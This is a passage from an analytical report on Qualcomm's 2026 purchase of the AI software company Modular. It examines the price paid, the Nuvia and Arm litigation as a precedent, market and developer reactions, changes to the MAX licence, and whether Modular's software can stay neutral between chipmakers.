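On 19 October Tenstorrent announced that it had raised $1.5 billion at a valuation of $6.2 billion. Keller told Bloomberg that the company had chosen to raise money instead of selling (Dina, 2026, *Tenstorrent raises $1.5B at $6.2B valuation after takeover talks*). This implies that a sale had been a real option, which is hard to reconcile with the July denial. Keller may have been denying only formal negotiations, or the serious bidder may have been another company.

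The reported price also looks doubtful in hindsight. The $6.2 billion includes the new money, so investors valued the existing business at $4.7 billion. An offer of $8 billion to $10 billion would have been 70% to 113% higher. Buyers normally pay a premium for control of a company, but this one would have been unusually large, and Tenstorrent's shareholders would have had to turn it down. More likely, Qualcomm never made a firm offer at that price.

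Tenstorrent would have given Qualcomm accelerators that customers could already buy, whereas Qualcomm's first HBC accelerator isn't due until mid-2027. In May, Tenstorrent's Galaxy servers ran models from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek in a demonstration that Keller called a turning point. But the purchase would have created a lot of overlap, leaving Qualcomm with a second accelerator design, a second RISC-V team after Ventana's, and another open-source set of AI software alongside Modular's. Qualcomm would also have had to absorb more than 1,000 people. At the share price just before the Modular announcement, paying in stock would have taken 39 million to 49 million shares, or about 4% of the enlarged company.

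As of the October funding round, Tenstorrent was still independent. It plans to spend the money on producing Galaxy servers in volume and on the processor designs it licenses to companies such as Samsung and LG. A sale to Qualcomm looks unlikely soon, though the new investors will eventually want to cash in their shares.

### Nuvia and the processors that came from it

Nuvia is the best-documented example of what Qualcomm does with a start-up it buys. Qualcomm bought Nuvia in 2021 for $1.4 billion, according to Evertiq's *Qualcomm declares “complete victory” over Arm in licensing dispute* (2025). Nuvia had set out to develop server processors that run Arm's instructions on cores Nuvia designed itself.

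Qualcomm put the technology into PCs first. The Oryon cores appeared in Snapdragon X laptops in mid-2024, about three years after the purchase, and in phones later that year. The acquired company was founded to make server CPUs, but Qualcomm doesn't expect revenue from its new server CPUs until 2028, seven years after the purchase.

The purchase also led to a long dispute with Arm. Arm sells two main kinds of licence. A technology licence lets a company use cores Arm has designed, while an architecture licence lets it design its own cores that run Arm's instructions. Nuvia and Qualcomm each had an architecture licence, on different terms.

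Arm argued that Qualcomm could not take over Nuvia's licence without Arm's consent, so the licence had terminated in March 2022 and Qualcomm had kept developing the designs without the right to do so. According to Tom's Hardware's *Qualcomm scores big win over Arm in contentious lawsuit*, Arm thought Qualcomm should have renegotiated its terms after the purchase. Arm sued in August 2022, asking the court to make Qualcomm stop using the technology and destroy it. Qualcomm replied that its own architecture licence covered its subsidiaries' work.

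In December 2024 a jury in Delaware found that Qualcomm had not breached Nuvia's licence and that Qualcomm's own licence covered the processors. The jury couldn't agree on whether Nuvia had breached the agreement. On 30 September 2025 the judge decided that question in Nuvia's favour, dismissed Arm's remaining claims and refused to order a new trial. Qualcomm (2025) called the ruling a "complete victory". Arm said it would appeal immediately (The Star, *Arm plans to appeal final ruling in Qualcomm dispute*, 2025), and it filed the next day. The appeal was still pending in July 2026, and there appears to have been no ruling since.

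Qualcomm had meanwhile sued Arm, alleging that Arm had withheld materials Qualcomm needed to test its processors and had improperly tried to terminate Qualcomm's licence. In October 2024 Arm had given Qualcomm 60 days to fix alleged breaches of that licence, but it withdrew the notice in January 2025.

On 13 October 2026, the jury in the second case found that Arm had breached the licence agreement and had intentionally interfered with Qualcomm's business relationship with Meta, but it rejected Qualcomm's other four claims. It awarded $1 for each successful claim, according to EconoTimes' *Qualcomm Wins Two Claims Against Arm, but Jury Awards Just $2* (2026), and both companies declared victory.

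Qualcomm was awarded only $2 in its case against Arm, but the verdict may still cost Arm more. Tom's Hardware's *Qualcomm wins architecture breach verdict against Arm but gets just $2* reports that the judge could suspend Qualcomm's royalty payments for five years. In *Qualcomm awarded $2 in battle against Arm*, Diaz (2026) expects the two companies to meet in court again.

The first case is still the more dangerous for Qualcomm, because Arm wants the designs destroyed. If Arm wins its appeal, another trial is more likely than an order to destroy them, but even a trial would leave customers unsure about the Oryon cores for months or years. Meta, the announced customer for Qualcomm's server CPUs, has an interest in the result. Ventana could give Qualcomm an alternative to Arm, but switching would be slow. A RISC-V core can't run programs compiled for Arm without translation, so software makers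 would have to rebuild them.

### What Nuvia can predict for Modular

Qualcomm turned Nuvia's technology into products that it sells in large numbers, but it also changed what the technology was for. It put Nuvia's cores in PCs and phones, where it already had customers, years before it put them in servers. If Modular follows the same pattern, its engineers will first finish whatever Qualcomm's next chips need, and its older plans may have to wait.

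The three-year delay is a poor basis for predicting Modular's schedule. A new processor core must be designed, manufactured and tested before anyone can use it. Modular's software already worked when Qualcomm bought the company, and moving it to a Qualcomm card took only months.

A lawsuit like Arm's also looks unlikely. Arm sued because Nuvia's designs depended on an Arm licence and Arm objected to Nuvia's new owner. Modular wrote much of its own software and built the rest on open-source projects such as LLVM and MLIR, whose licences don't end when a company is sold. Modular could have confidential agreements with other chipmakers that restrict what Qualcomm may see, but none has complained publicly.

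Nuvia is the least useful precedent for predicting how Qualcomm will treat Modular's users. Nuvia had no product on the market, so Qualcomm could redirect its work without disappointing outside customers. Modular had paying customers and programmers who had written Mojo code, some of it for other companies' chips. Arduino is a closer comparison because it had a large community and a tradition of open-source work. But Qualcomm agreed to buy Arduino only in October 2025, and a year or so is too short to show whether Qualcomm will keep investing in the parts of Arduino's business that don't sell Qualcomm chips.

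Keeping the staff may matter more at Modular than it did at Nuvia. A finished processor core keeps working after its designers leave, so the loss may not show until the next generation. Modular's software needs new kernels for each new kind of chip and for many new models, so customers could notice the loss of a few key engineers within months. The four-year condition covers only some of Modular's executives, and the terms for everyone else are not public. Qualcomm also hasn't published how many of Nuvia's engineers stayed.

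## How did investors, analysts and developers react?

Qualcomm's shares fell 8% on 23 June 2026, after the first report of the talks with Modular, and rose 14% in after-hours trading the next day. Neither move is good evidence of what investors thought of Modular, because bigger news affected the shares on both days. Industry analysts mostly approved of the purchase, while developers were divided.

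### The share price in June

Qualcomm's shares rose 6.2% to $226.11 on 18 June, before the acquisition news, on almost three times their usual trading volume. MarketBeat's *Qualcomm (NASDAQ:QCOM) Shares Up 6.2%* (2026) links the rise to hopes for the investor day on 24 June.

*Qualcomm Stock Slides Amid Modular Acquisition Talks* (McCandless, 2026) reports that Qualcomm's shares were down 6.9% before the market opened on the morning after Bloomberg's report on the talks. They closed down 8% at $204.13. StockStory's *Why Qualcomm (QCOM) Shares Are Falling Today* (2026) gives the drop as 8.6%, perhaps measured during trading, and attributes it instead to South Korean media reports that SK Hynix was slowing its expansion of the memory used in AI accelerators. Chip stocks fell widely, with Micron losing 11% and Nvidia about 3.6%.

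Qualcomm's shares fell more than Nvidia's, so the Modular report may have played some part. But Qualcomm lost about $19 billion in market value, nearly five times Modular's reported price. Even an investor who thought Modular was worthless had reason to value the shares only about 1.7% lower, unless they also took the purchase as a sign that Qualcomm would waste money elsewhere.

The regular session on 24 June is slightly better evidence of how investors viewed the deal. Qualcomm announced it before its investor day began at 2:15 p.m. in New York, so for part of the day investors knew about Modular but not about the new targets. Qualcomm's shares were down 4.7% in the afternoon and closed 3.5% lower at about $197. However, South Korea's main share index had just fallen 10%, and investors were expecting higher US interest rates.

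Qualcomm's shares jumped 14% after the market closed, by which time the company had presented two new chips, a supply agreement with Meta and its $40 billion revenue target. It had also forecast adjusted earnings of $18 a share for fiscal 2029, compared with the $15.26 analysts expected, according to SiliconANGLE's *Qualcomm shares jump 14% on Modular acquisition, guidance upgrade* (2026). The jump added about $29 billion to Qualcomm's value. If investors had decided that Modular was worth twice its price, that alone would have justified a rise of less than 2%. Micron's results, also due that evening, could have moved any chip stock.

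Most of the jump soon disappeared. The Miami Herald reported that the shares were up as much as 15% in the evening and about 8% before the market opened on 25 June. Barchart's *Why Qualcomm (QCOM) Stock Is Up Today* puts the gain in the morning session at 4.3%. That put the price at about $205, almost exactly where the shares had closed before the announcement.

### From the closing to the November results

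| Date | Share price | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 22 June | about $222 | last close before the report of the talks |
| 23 June | $204.13 | report of the talks; chip stocks fall |
| 24 June | about $197 | deal announced; chip stocks fall again |
| 16 July | $171.25 | lowest since May |
| 28 July | about $172 | deal closes |
| 30 July | $146.30 | lowest since April, after a weak profit forecast |
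| 31 August | $168.94 | highest in five weeks |
| about 25 November | $168.66 | three weeks after the annual results |

The July and August prices, except the price when the deal closed, come from Trading Economics' *Qualcomm Stock Price Hits 10-week Low* (2026). Modular's owners received their Qualcomm shares just before one of the steepest falls. Between 28 and 30 July, the 18 million shares lost roughly $460 million in value.

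Qualcomm reported its June-quarter results on 29 July, and Investing.com's *QUALCOMM Incorporated (QCOM)* (2026) attributes a 7% drop in its shares that evening to worries about Apple. Qualcomm also forecast adjusted earnings of $2.05 to $2.25 a share for the September quarter, below the $2.36 to $2.38 analysts had expected, according to Quartz (2026).

The November results drew a similar reaction. Revenue beat forecasts, but the shares opened 14% down on 5 November and later traded about 9% lower. Headlines collected in Stock Analysis' *QUALCOMM Incorporated (QCOM)* attribute the fall to weak phone-chip sales, a disappointing profit forecast and low margins on custom chips, and none mentions Modular. Chip stocks were also falling because investors feared that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data-centre construction.

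On 6 November Alphabet disclosed a new stake of nearly 3 million Qualcomm shares, worth $548 million, which the press described as a bet on Qualcomm's data-centre plans. Alphabet may instead have received some or all of the shares in exchange for its venture arm GV's share of Modular, though neither company has confirmed this. GV had led Modular's first funding round, and Alphabet's Qualcomm stake appeared in the same quarter in which Modular's owners were paid in Qualcomm shares.

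### What Modular adds to Qualcomm's costs

On the July call, Palkhiwala forecast adjusted operating expenses of about $2.7 billion for the September quarter, "reflecting the acquisition of Modular" and more spending on data-centre products. Qualcomm has not published Modular's running costs, and the forecast doesn't separate them from the data-centre spending.

Modular's losses before the sale give a rough estimate of its effect on Qualcomm's forecast. It was spending at least $10 million a month more than it earned, or $30 million a quarter, which is about 1% of $2.7 billion. After tax, that would reduce Qualcomm's earnings by 2 to 3 cents a share. The new shares, outstanding for two-thirds of the quarter, would reduce earnings per share by about the same amount. Together these effects come to about 5 cents, while the midpoint of Qualcomm's forecast was 22 cents below what analysts expected.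 Modular was therefore probably a minor cause of the disappointment, although its costs may have grown under Qualcomm.

The $2.7 billion figure also excludes most share-based pay, so it will not include much of what Qualcomm pays Modular's executives to stay. Qualcomm (2026) reported $3.6 billion of research, selling and administrative costs for the June quarter under standard accounting rules, which count such pay.

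Chris Caso of Wolfe Research asked on the call where spending would go after the recent acquisitions. Palkhiwala replied that the investor-day guidance had not changed. Qualcomm's *Investor Day 2026 Business Update* (2026) shows adjusted operating expenses falling from about 23% of revenue in fiscal 2026 to between 19% and 20% in fiscal 2029. With these expenses at $2.7 billion a quarter, Qualcomm would need annual revenue of $54 billion to $57 billion to reach that range, up from $43 billion in fiscal 2026. The plan therefore depends much more on sales growth than on savings at Modular.

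Six other analysts asked questions on the call, which took place on the day Qualcomm announced the closing. They asked about margins, Apple, memory, cars and data-centre customers, but nobody asked about Modular's software.

### Did Qualcomm pay too much?

The agreed price was 2.4 times Modular's valuation nine months earlier. Modular's revenue is unknown, but a buyer paying 20 times annual revenue for a fast-growing software company would need it to earn $155 million a year to justify the $3.1 billion value at closing. Nothing Modular has disclosed suggests that it earned that much. Qualcomm paid between $15 million and $21 million per employee, depending on whether Modular had 200 employees or 150.

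NAND Research's *Qualcomm Acquires Modular for its Hardware-Agnostic AI Software Layer* calls the price "steep" but defends it. It argues that Qualcomm was buying a scarce asset and a rare team, and that software for directing AI work to different chips is worth more to a chipmaker than on its own. The firm discloses that it does paid work for many technology companies, possibly including those it discusses.

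Other deals offer some guide to the price, although three of the four earlier figures below come from press reports, not from the companies.

| Deal | Date | Price | What the buyer obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and OctoAI | 2024 | about $250 million, reported | software for tuning and serving models on different chips |
| AMD and Silo AI | 2024 | $665 million, announced | an AI laboratory that builds models for businesses |
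| Nvidia and Run:ai | 2024 | about $700 million, reported | software for sharing GPUs between jobs |
| Nvidia and Groq | December 2025 | about $20 billion, reported | a licence to inference-chip technology, and much of the team |
| Qualcomm and Modular | 2026 | $3.1 billion at closing | software for running models on different chips |

OctoAI's technology is the closest match to Modular's. Its founders had created TVM, an open-source compiler that adapts AI models to different chips, and they sold a hosted inference service, as Modular does. Qualcomm paid about 12 times OctoAI's price for Modular, but the market had changed a lot between the two deals. Modular's valuation nearly tripled between 2023 and 2025, and a small inference company had become far more valuable to a chipmaker trying to catch up.

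The Groq deal makes Modular's premium look more ordinary. Nvidia paid about 2.9 times the $6.9 billion at which investors had valued Groq three months earlier. But Groq had working chips and data centres full of them, and Nvidia licensed the technology without buying the company.

Based on these comparisons, Qualcomm paid far more than chipmakers had paid for AI software in 2024, at a high but not unprecedented premium. We can't tell from them whether Modular was worth the price, because none of the sellers published enough revenue data to compare price with sales.

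### Analysts for and against

Industry analysts were mostly favourable. Holger Mueller of Constellation Research called the deal a "strategic move" beyond hardware into infrastructure software. But he said Modular must keep working across different makers' chips under an owner with its own inference products (Constellation Research, *Qualcomm acquires Modular to add open software chops*, 2026).

ABI Research's *Dragonfly Roadmap Plus Modular Acquisition Dominate Investor Day* was also positive. It suggested that Qualcomm install its AI200, AI250 and AI300 accelerators in Modular Cloud and sell access to popular open models on them. Developers could then judge the chips by speed and price without buying any, and their use of the service might persuade cloud companies to order the hardware. That seems sensible, particularly since independent figures for Qualcomm's accelerators are scarce.

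GSMA Intelligence's *Qualcomm Investor Day 2026* is more cautious. It describes Qualcomm's record of entering new markets as a credible basis for success, but says the outcome of the company's bets, including Modular, "remains to be seen".

The clearest financial warning came from yogesh002 (2026), a private investor who otherwise likes Qualcomm. In *Qualcomm (QCOM)*, written in July, the investor called Modular's software "unproven against Nvidia CUDA" and noted that Qualcomm had never shipped data-centre chips at scale. The investor thought Qualcomm might have to write down some of the goodwill from Modular and Alphawave if it reached only $3 billion of its $5 billion data-centre target for fiscal 2027.

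No named analyst seems to have opposed Qualcomm's purchase of Modular outright. TMGM's *Qualcomm Nears Acquisition of AI Chip Startup Modular Inc* cites Bernstein on the risks of carrying out and integrating an acquisition, but those comments were about the possible purchase of Tenstorrent.

Analysts' ratings of Qualcomm changed little. On 23 June, 11 of the 33 analysts covering the company recommended buying the shares, 20 were neutral and 2 recommended selling. By late November the figures were 10, 24 and 3. Cantor Fitzgerald raised its price target from $150 to $200 on the day the Modular news emerged, but kept its neutral rating. The ratings and price target apply to Qualcomm as a whole, and Modular is a small part of it.

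### Developers on the forum and Hacker News

The developers who commented cared more about Mojo's future than about the price. Their comments below are individual opinions, many posted under pseudonyms, and may not reflect what most developers thought.

In the announcement thread on Modular's forum, a user called monte wrote that the sale would not ease existing fears of a "rug-pull", in which a company attracts users to a project and then changes the terms. Modular was sold before Mojo reached version 1.0. Monte argued that most programmers won't build on a language that its community doesn't control, and asked for an independent owner like the Rust Foundation, which looks after the Rust language.

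Another user, Yordan, called this silly because developing a language costs money, which a large company can provide. Yordan pointed to Swift at Apple and to React and PyTorch at Meta. Monte replied that React and PyTorch now belong to independent foundations, and that Qualcomm, unlike Lattner, had made no promises to Mojo's users. Monte still trusted Lattner personally. Modular's staff answered that they would release Mojo as open source that year as planned, but left other questions for a later meeting.

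A third user was simply pleased, and expected Qualcomm's help to make it easier to run Mojo on NPUs.

Commenters on Hacker News, a site popular with programmers, were more sceptical about the buyer. One called Qualcomm "the worst outcome for Mojo" of all possible acquirers. Another answered that Nuvia's processors had been a great success under Qualcomm, and a third brought up Nuvia's delays and the lawsuits with Arm. Several people praised Modular's engineers. One commenter found it funny that Lattner was selling to a hardware company after years of explaining why hardware companies fail at AI software. Someone replied that this might be why Qualcomm wanted him.

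A few comments were about the product. One developer thought Mojo would do better as a language for GPUs alone, because good CPU code and good GPU code look so different. Another had installed Mojo as soon as it came out but never got past toy examples, and asked whether anyone had used it extensively. Nobody had replied several hours later, which is weak evidence but consistent with how little public evidence there is of Mojo being used in production outside Modular.

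Lattner wrote that the deal would "mark a new era in open software development for Qualcomm". Tsai, a Mac software developer who quoted Lattner's post, had not used Mojo, but commented in August that it seemed more pragmatic than Swift and appeared to fix some of Swift's mistakes. Few other named engineers outside Modular seem to have published an opinion on the deal.

In August, Modular kept its open-source promise by releasing the code under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets even Qualcomm's competitors use and change it. Modular did not meet monte's main request, which was to give the language to an independent foundation.

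### Rivals, cloud companies and customers

Nvidia and AMD appear to have made no public comment on the sale, although Modular's software runs on both companies' chips. The large cloud companies also seem to have made none. They lose nothing by staying silent, and AMD in particular benefits when more software runs well on its GPUs, whoever owns it.

Modular's customers have not said much either. MiniMax and Oracle were on the programme for the August conference, but both had agreed to take part before the sale became public. No named customer seems to have announced that it was leaving because of Qualcomm.

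## Can software owned by a chipmaker stay neutral between chips?

Modular's founders argued in 2022 that AI software needed a neutral company with no hardware to favour, and Modular now belongs to a chip designer. Qualcomm's rivals have lost nothing visible so far. Modular still supports their chips, and its licence terms for those chips are better than when the company was independent. But because no independent body or published contract binds Qualcomm, both the support and the terms depend on its interests and promises, which four months is too short to test.

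### Why support for rivals might decline

Qualcomm earns money when customers buy its accelerators, but when a customer runs MAX on an AMD GPU, AMD makes the sale and Qualcomm earns at most a hosting fee. Holger Mueller of Constellation Research raised this problem on the day of the announcement. NAND Research later called Modular's dependence on a single owner its weakest point, because other hardware companies have had no time to test whether Qualcomm will stay neutral.

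Modular also needs rival chipmakers' help to support their chips well. Chipmakers often give software partners documents, simulators and early samples months before a launch, so that models run on the first day. A chipmaker that gives these to Modular now shows its plans to a competitor. Lattner and Davis both hold Qualcomm titles, as do Modular's heads of engineering and product management. Companies can separate the teams that handle different partners' secrets, but Qualcomm does not appear to have published any such arrangement.

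Secrecy matters less once a chip is on sale. Nvidia documents PTX publicly and AMD develops its LLVM code generator in the open, so Modular's engineers can support both companies' GPUs without confidential help, though they would start later than they would with it.

Engineers' time is probably the tighter limit. Modular had 150 to 200 people at the time of the sale. They now have to bring MAX to several Qualcomm accelerators and to Snapdragon while finishing the ports to Google's and Amazon's chips. Nvidia and AMD also keep releasing new GPUs that need new kernels. If a manager can finish only one kernel on time, for a Qualcomm chip or an AMD one, the manager has a reason to put Qualcomm's first because Qualcomm is the employer. Qualcomm can afford to hire more engineers, but few people write such kernels well.

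Any loss of neutrality would probably be hard to notice. Dropping support for AMD's GPUs would cause an outcry, but leaving their kernels a year out of date might go unnoticed for months. Programs would still run on every chip, so Modular could keep advertising portability even while they ran slower than they should on AMD's GPUs.

### Why Qualcomm might keep supporting them

Most AI developers already work on Nvidia's GPUs. If Mojo and MAX ran well only on Qualcomm's chips, few of those developers would learn them, and Qualcomm would have paid $3.1 billion for another proprietary toolkit. The software can bring in customers only if they adopt it on the chips they already own and later find it easy to move to Qualcomm's.

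In *Qualcomm opens Mojo to challenge CUDA*, Peddie (2026) argues that Qualcomm loses nothing by giving the compiler away, because it was never going to make its money back from compiler licences. If software stops tying customers to one chipmaker, they will compare chips on speed, power and price, which is how Qualcomm would rather compete. Its executives have taken the same position in public. Ahn reported that Lattner said at Qualcomm's September summit that developers should be free to choose the best hardware for each use.

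Supporting rivals' chips can be profitable for Qualcomm. As a hypothetical example, suppose it spends $10 million a year on 20 engineers who keep MAX fast on Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs, and their work attracts 100 companies. At a gross margin of 50%, Qualcomm breaks even if two of those companies later buy $10 million each of its accelerators a year. The same engineers might still earn Qualcomm more by tuning MAX for its own chips.

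Qualcomm also has more reason to support Nvidia's customers than AMD's, because most developers use Nvidia's GPUs. Fewer use AMD's, and AMD's accelerators compete with Qualcomm's for buyers who want an alternative to Nvidia. Qualcomm's incentive to support rival chips could also weaken if Mojo succeeds. Once many companies depend on Mojo, Qualcomm needs it to run well enough on rival chips to keep those users, but no better than it runs on Qualcomm's own.

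### What Modular has done since the sale

Modular has opened its software quickly, though it had planned some of this before Qualcomm became involved. It released Mojo 1.0 on 11 August 2026 and published the compiler's source code a week later, under the Apache 2.0 licence with LLVM exceptions. The exceptions concern programs compiled with Mojo. According to FOSS Force, developers don't have to release these programs under Apache or any other open-source licence. Peddie adds that they don't have to include the credits that Apache normally requires.

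Modular had promised the release before the deal, as Peddie also points out, so it is weak evidence that Qualcomm made Modular more open. It does show that Qualcomm let Modular keep its promise when it could have cancelled the release.

Before the sale, Modular accepted outside changes to its public code only in Mojo's standard library, MAX's kernels, code examples and the Mojo documentation. It began accepting changes to the compiler on 17 September, with Mojo 1.1, sooner than it had promised. It also moved its internal list of compiler issues to a public site, according to Linuxiac's *Mojo 1.1 Programming Language Opens Its Compiler to External Contributions* (2026).

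The opening of MAX is better evidence about Qualcomm, because Modular is known to have promised to open only Mojo before the deal. On 22 October Modular published MAX's back ends for CPUs and for Nvidia, AMD and Apple chips. It plans to publish those for Qualcomm's Dragonfly and Google's TPU "in the coming months". Outsiders can study and adapt the code for rivals' chips before the code for Qualcomm's. The most likely reason is that the Dragonfly and TPU ports are newer and less finished. That explanation will look much less plausible if Modular publishes the TPU code and keeps the Dragonfly code closed.

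Modular has also pledged to keep supporting and optimising for hardware "that competes directly with Qualcomm Technologies' platforms". The pledge doesn't specify which chips Modular will support, how soon after their launch, or how fast the software should run on them.

Modular's support for today's Nvidia and AMD GPUs is weak evidence of its priorities under Qualcomm, because its engineers did most of that work before the sale, when the company was independent.

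### How the MAX licence changed

Modular's licence favoured some chips over others even before Qualcomm bought the company. In April 2025, Modular made Mojo and MAX free for commercial use on CPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, but told customers with other chips to get in touch (Modular, 2025). By March 2026, it allowed unlimited commercial use on chips that run x86, Arm or Nvidia's PTX instructions, but limited it to eight accelerators of any other kind. One eight-GPU AMD server was enough to reach that limit. In the forum thread *MojoLang and MAX Open Source & Licensing Clarification*, a user objected to the rule and expected "fully free usage across all supported hardware types".

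The March terms gave Nvidia's customers an advantage over AMD's, and they also restricted new chipmakers. A company that wanted to run its application on its own custom hardware had to ask Modular in writing, and Modular could refuse at its sole discretion. Modular dropped the device limits in August, after Qualcomm bought it.

| | Terms of March 2026 | MAX licence of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
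| Commercial use | free within the device limits | free |
| Devices | unlimited x86, Arm and Nvidia; eight others in total | unlimited |
| The user's own custom chips | only with Modular's permission | no permission needed |
| Reading and changing the source | reverse engineering banned | allowed |
| Distributing modified versions | banned | allowed as compiled code |
| Display of Modular's brand | on every commercial product that includes the software | on hosted services sold to other organisations |
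| Who may use the data collected from users | Modular | Modular and its affiliates |

Modular's *MAX License* lets any person or company use MAX commercially, change it and build products on it without paying. The right is perpetual unless the user breaks the terms. AMD could write kernels for a new GPU, add them to MAX and ship the result to its customers, even if Qualcomm objected.

AMD could ship only the compiled version, however. The licence allows users to publish modified source code only in a copy of Modular's repository, and only to contribute to a Modular project. Nobody can therefore run an independent open-source version of all of MAX, so the software is source available rather than open source. Modular says the restriction is meant to prevent fragmentation, in which every platform develops its own incompatible version. That is a real danger for software meant to unify different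 chips, but the restriction also leaves Qualcomm in control of the only public version.

Another clause bans users from feeding MAX to an AI system to produce a substitute. They may use AI to read, explain or improve MAX, or to write software that works with it. AI agents can now rewrite large programs cheaply, so the clause rules out what might be the quickest way to build an independent replacement.

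The March terms let Modular use the data it collected from users' copies of its software for any purpose. The October licence extends this right to Modular's affiliates, which now include Qualcomm, but does not list what Modular collects. If the data included which chips customers use and how fast MAX runs on them, Qualcomm could learn a good deal about its competitors' customers. Companies can look through the public source code for the part that gathers the data.

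The patent clause is also narrow. It covers MAX "as delivered to You by Modular", so it may not cover modified versions. Modular is the one granting it, and the clause doesn't mention Qualcomm's patents. Qualcomm earns billions of dollars a year from patent licensing, so a chipmaker would probably want a clearer promise before building on MAX.

According to an answer in the forum thread *How much does it cost to use Modlar products?*, Modular's earlier terms barred companies from selling AI infrastructure or inference services built on Mojo or MAX, mostly to protect Modular from competition. The October licence allows such services, but a company that sells one to other organisations must display a Modular mark and get written approval for each use of the mark.

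Modular can change the licence for later releases. Users may keep running a version they have already downloaded under its original terms.

### What an open licence guarantees

Apache 2.0 gives everyone a permanent right to copy, change and sell the Mojo code that Modular has published. If Qualcomm closed Mojo next year, AMD or a group of users could fork it, which means taking the last public version and developing it independently. That possibility also discourages Qualcomm from closing Mojo if it wants to keep its users.

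A fork would start at a serious disadvantage. Most of the people who know the compiler well work for Qualcomm, and some executives forfeit shares if they leave within four years. The fork would probably need a new name, because Modular's trademark policy lets the company revoke permission to use the Mojo name at any time and for any reason.

A fork of Mojo, Modular's programming language, would be practical for a company like AMD, but a complete public replacement for Modular's software would take much more work. The fork's developers could use MAX's kernels, which Modular released under Apache 2.0, but could not publish their own version of the graph compiler or the hardware back ends. In August, anyone customising MAX's kernels or models also still needed a compiler that Modular had built.

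A licence also does not oblige anyone to support a new chip. AMD can write that support itself, but it would then be doing work that Modular's software was supposed to reduce.

Modular's staff also decide which outside changes to accept. Modular believes that the best languages come from "small and tight-knit design teams (not committees)" that take advice from a wider community. This is reasonable for a young language, since committees tend to add every member's favourite feature. But under this arrangement, AMD can propose a change to Mojo but has no vote on it. For MAX, Modular is accepting bug fixes first and plans to accept other kinds of changes later.

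Peddie asks why Qualcomm didn't hand Mojo to Khronos, the industry consortium behind the OpenCL and Vulkan standards. NAND Research compares Modular with the UXL Foundation, where Intel, Google and other companies jointly develop oneAPI, a specification for programming different accelerators. The firm thinks Modular can move faster than a consortium but depends on Qualcomm's continued investment and neutrality.

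Modular plans an alliance programme for chipmakers, model developers, cloud companies and data-centre operators, and said in October that the programme would launch within a few months. It promises that partners will help shape the platform, but has not explained whether they will have votes or only give advice. Rivals with votes could block a change that hurt them, but if they can only advise, Qualcomm would be free to ignore them.

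### Which rivals took part in the August conference?

AMD sent a speaker to Modular's conference on 18 August. ServeTheHome's *Qualcomm Modular Open-Sourced at ModCon 2026* (2026) calls the appearance "a big deal" and names the speaker only as "Anush", presumably Anush Elangovan, a senior AI software executive at AMD. NAND Research also considers the appearance significant, because AMD competes with Qualcomm in PC and data-centre processors. Neither reports that AMD promised engineers, money or early access to its chips. AMD benefits from any software that makes its GPUs easier to use, and speaking at a conference takes little effort.

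d-Matrix, a start-up that designs inference chips, described its relationship with Modular as a partnership. Its chief executive, Sid Sheth, praised open standards in a statement that Modular published, but did not give a date for running MAX on d-Matrix's hardware. Small chipmakers have the strongest reason to accept Qualcomm's ownership, since few of them can afford to build all this software themselves.

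Microsoft's promise to help bring Mojo to Windows was the most concrete commitment. It came from the Windows team and concerns developers' PCs. It does not commit Microsoft's cloud business to MAX, or to putting Modular's software on the accelerators Microsoft designs.

Modular announced support for Google's and Amazon's accelerators at the same event but published no statement from either company. HTEC, not Google, ported Modular's software to Google's TPUs. Modular had advertised Paige Bailey of Google DeepMind as a speaker, which shows some interest but is not a commitment from Google's chip business. There is no sign that Nvidia took part, although Modular had named it among its "co-architects" in 2025.

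### What happened to other neutral software

VMware, the server-software company to which one investor compared Modular, is the most encouraging precedent. The storage company EMC bought VMware in 2004, when many of VMware's customers stored their data on equipment from EMC's competitors. EMC ran VMware as a separate business, which continued to support rivals' equipment. In 2007 EMC sold a minority of VMware's shares, and Intel and Cisco bought some of them. This gave VMware outside shareholders who would lose money if it favoured EMC. VMware also made large profits, which EMC would have put at risk by driving away customers.

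OctoAI's customers did much worse, because Nvidia bought the company in September 2024 and shut down its hosted service within weeks. The founders' open-source compiler, TVM, survived because it already belonged to the Apache Software Foundation.

In 2022, Intel was in a position closer to Qualcomm's today. It was trying to catch up with Nvidia in GPUs when it bought Codeplay, a Scottish company whose tools let one program run on several makers' chips. Codeplay then released add-ons that let Intel's compiler produce code for Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs, and it retired its own compiler in 2023. Users could still write portable programs, but they now depended on Intel's tools to do so.

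Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but the owners' incentives explain the results fairly well. Nvidia led the market and had little use for software that made its chips easier to replace. Intel was behind and wanted developers to be able to switch chips. Qualcomm is also behind, so there is good reason to expect it to keep supporting Nvidia's GPUs. But Modular lacks VMware's protections. It has no outside shareholders, its leaders are Qualcomm executives, and there is no evidence yet that it makes a profit worth protecting. What happened to OctoAI is most relevant to Modular Cloud customers, because an open-source licence cannot keep a hosted service running.

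### Signs that Modular is losing its neutrality

Outsiders can watch most of the likely changes, though several will take a year or more to show.

| Warning sign | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| New Nvidia and AMD GPUs wait much longer for MAX than new Qualcomm chips do | too early to judge |
| Modular stops testing rivals' GPUs for serving | its August list had one Nvidia GPU, three AMD GPUs and no Qualcomm chips |
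| MAX keeps getting faster on Qualcomm's accelerators but not on AMD's | no regular public measurements |
| Modular rejects or delays outsiders' changes for rival chips | compiler changes accepted since September; little record yet |
| The code for Qualcomm's chips stays closed | publication promised |
| Device limits return to the MAX licence | removed in August |
| Large rivals stay out of the alliance, or join without votes | programme not yet launched |

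A drop in MAX's speed on AMD's GPUs would matter most to customers, but nobody measures it regularly. A cloud company could do this cheaply by running each new release of MAX and vLLM on the same AMD GPU, with the same models and number of users. One poor result would mean little, since AMD's engineers also improve vLLM and either program can have a bad release. If MAX fell further behind vLLM over three or four releases while improving on Qualcomm's chips, neglect of AMD's GPUs would be a likely explanation.

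## Could Modular's software loosen the hold of CUDA?

Modular's software could weaken part of Nvidia's advantage, mainly for companies that write their own kernels and want to move them between different makers' chips. But by late 2026 the largest AI companies were already running models on Google's, Amazon's and AMD's chips without it, and many smaller ones used serving software that spared them from working with CUDA directly. AI agents had also begun writing kernels for new chips in days, which threatens both Nvidia's position and Modular's business.

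### Where Nvidia's advantage comes from

In *Democratizing AI Compute, Part 3*, Lattner (2025) traces CUDA's success to gaming. Nvidia kept its cheap gaming GPUs compatible with its expensive data-centre ones, so students could learn CUDA on a desktop PC and later run the same programs on a server. In 2012 researchers trained AlexNet, the neural network that set off the deep-learning boom, on two gaming GPUs. Since then, programmers have kept writing code for CUDA and have grown used to working with it.

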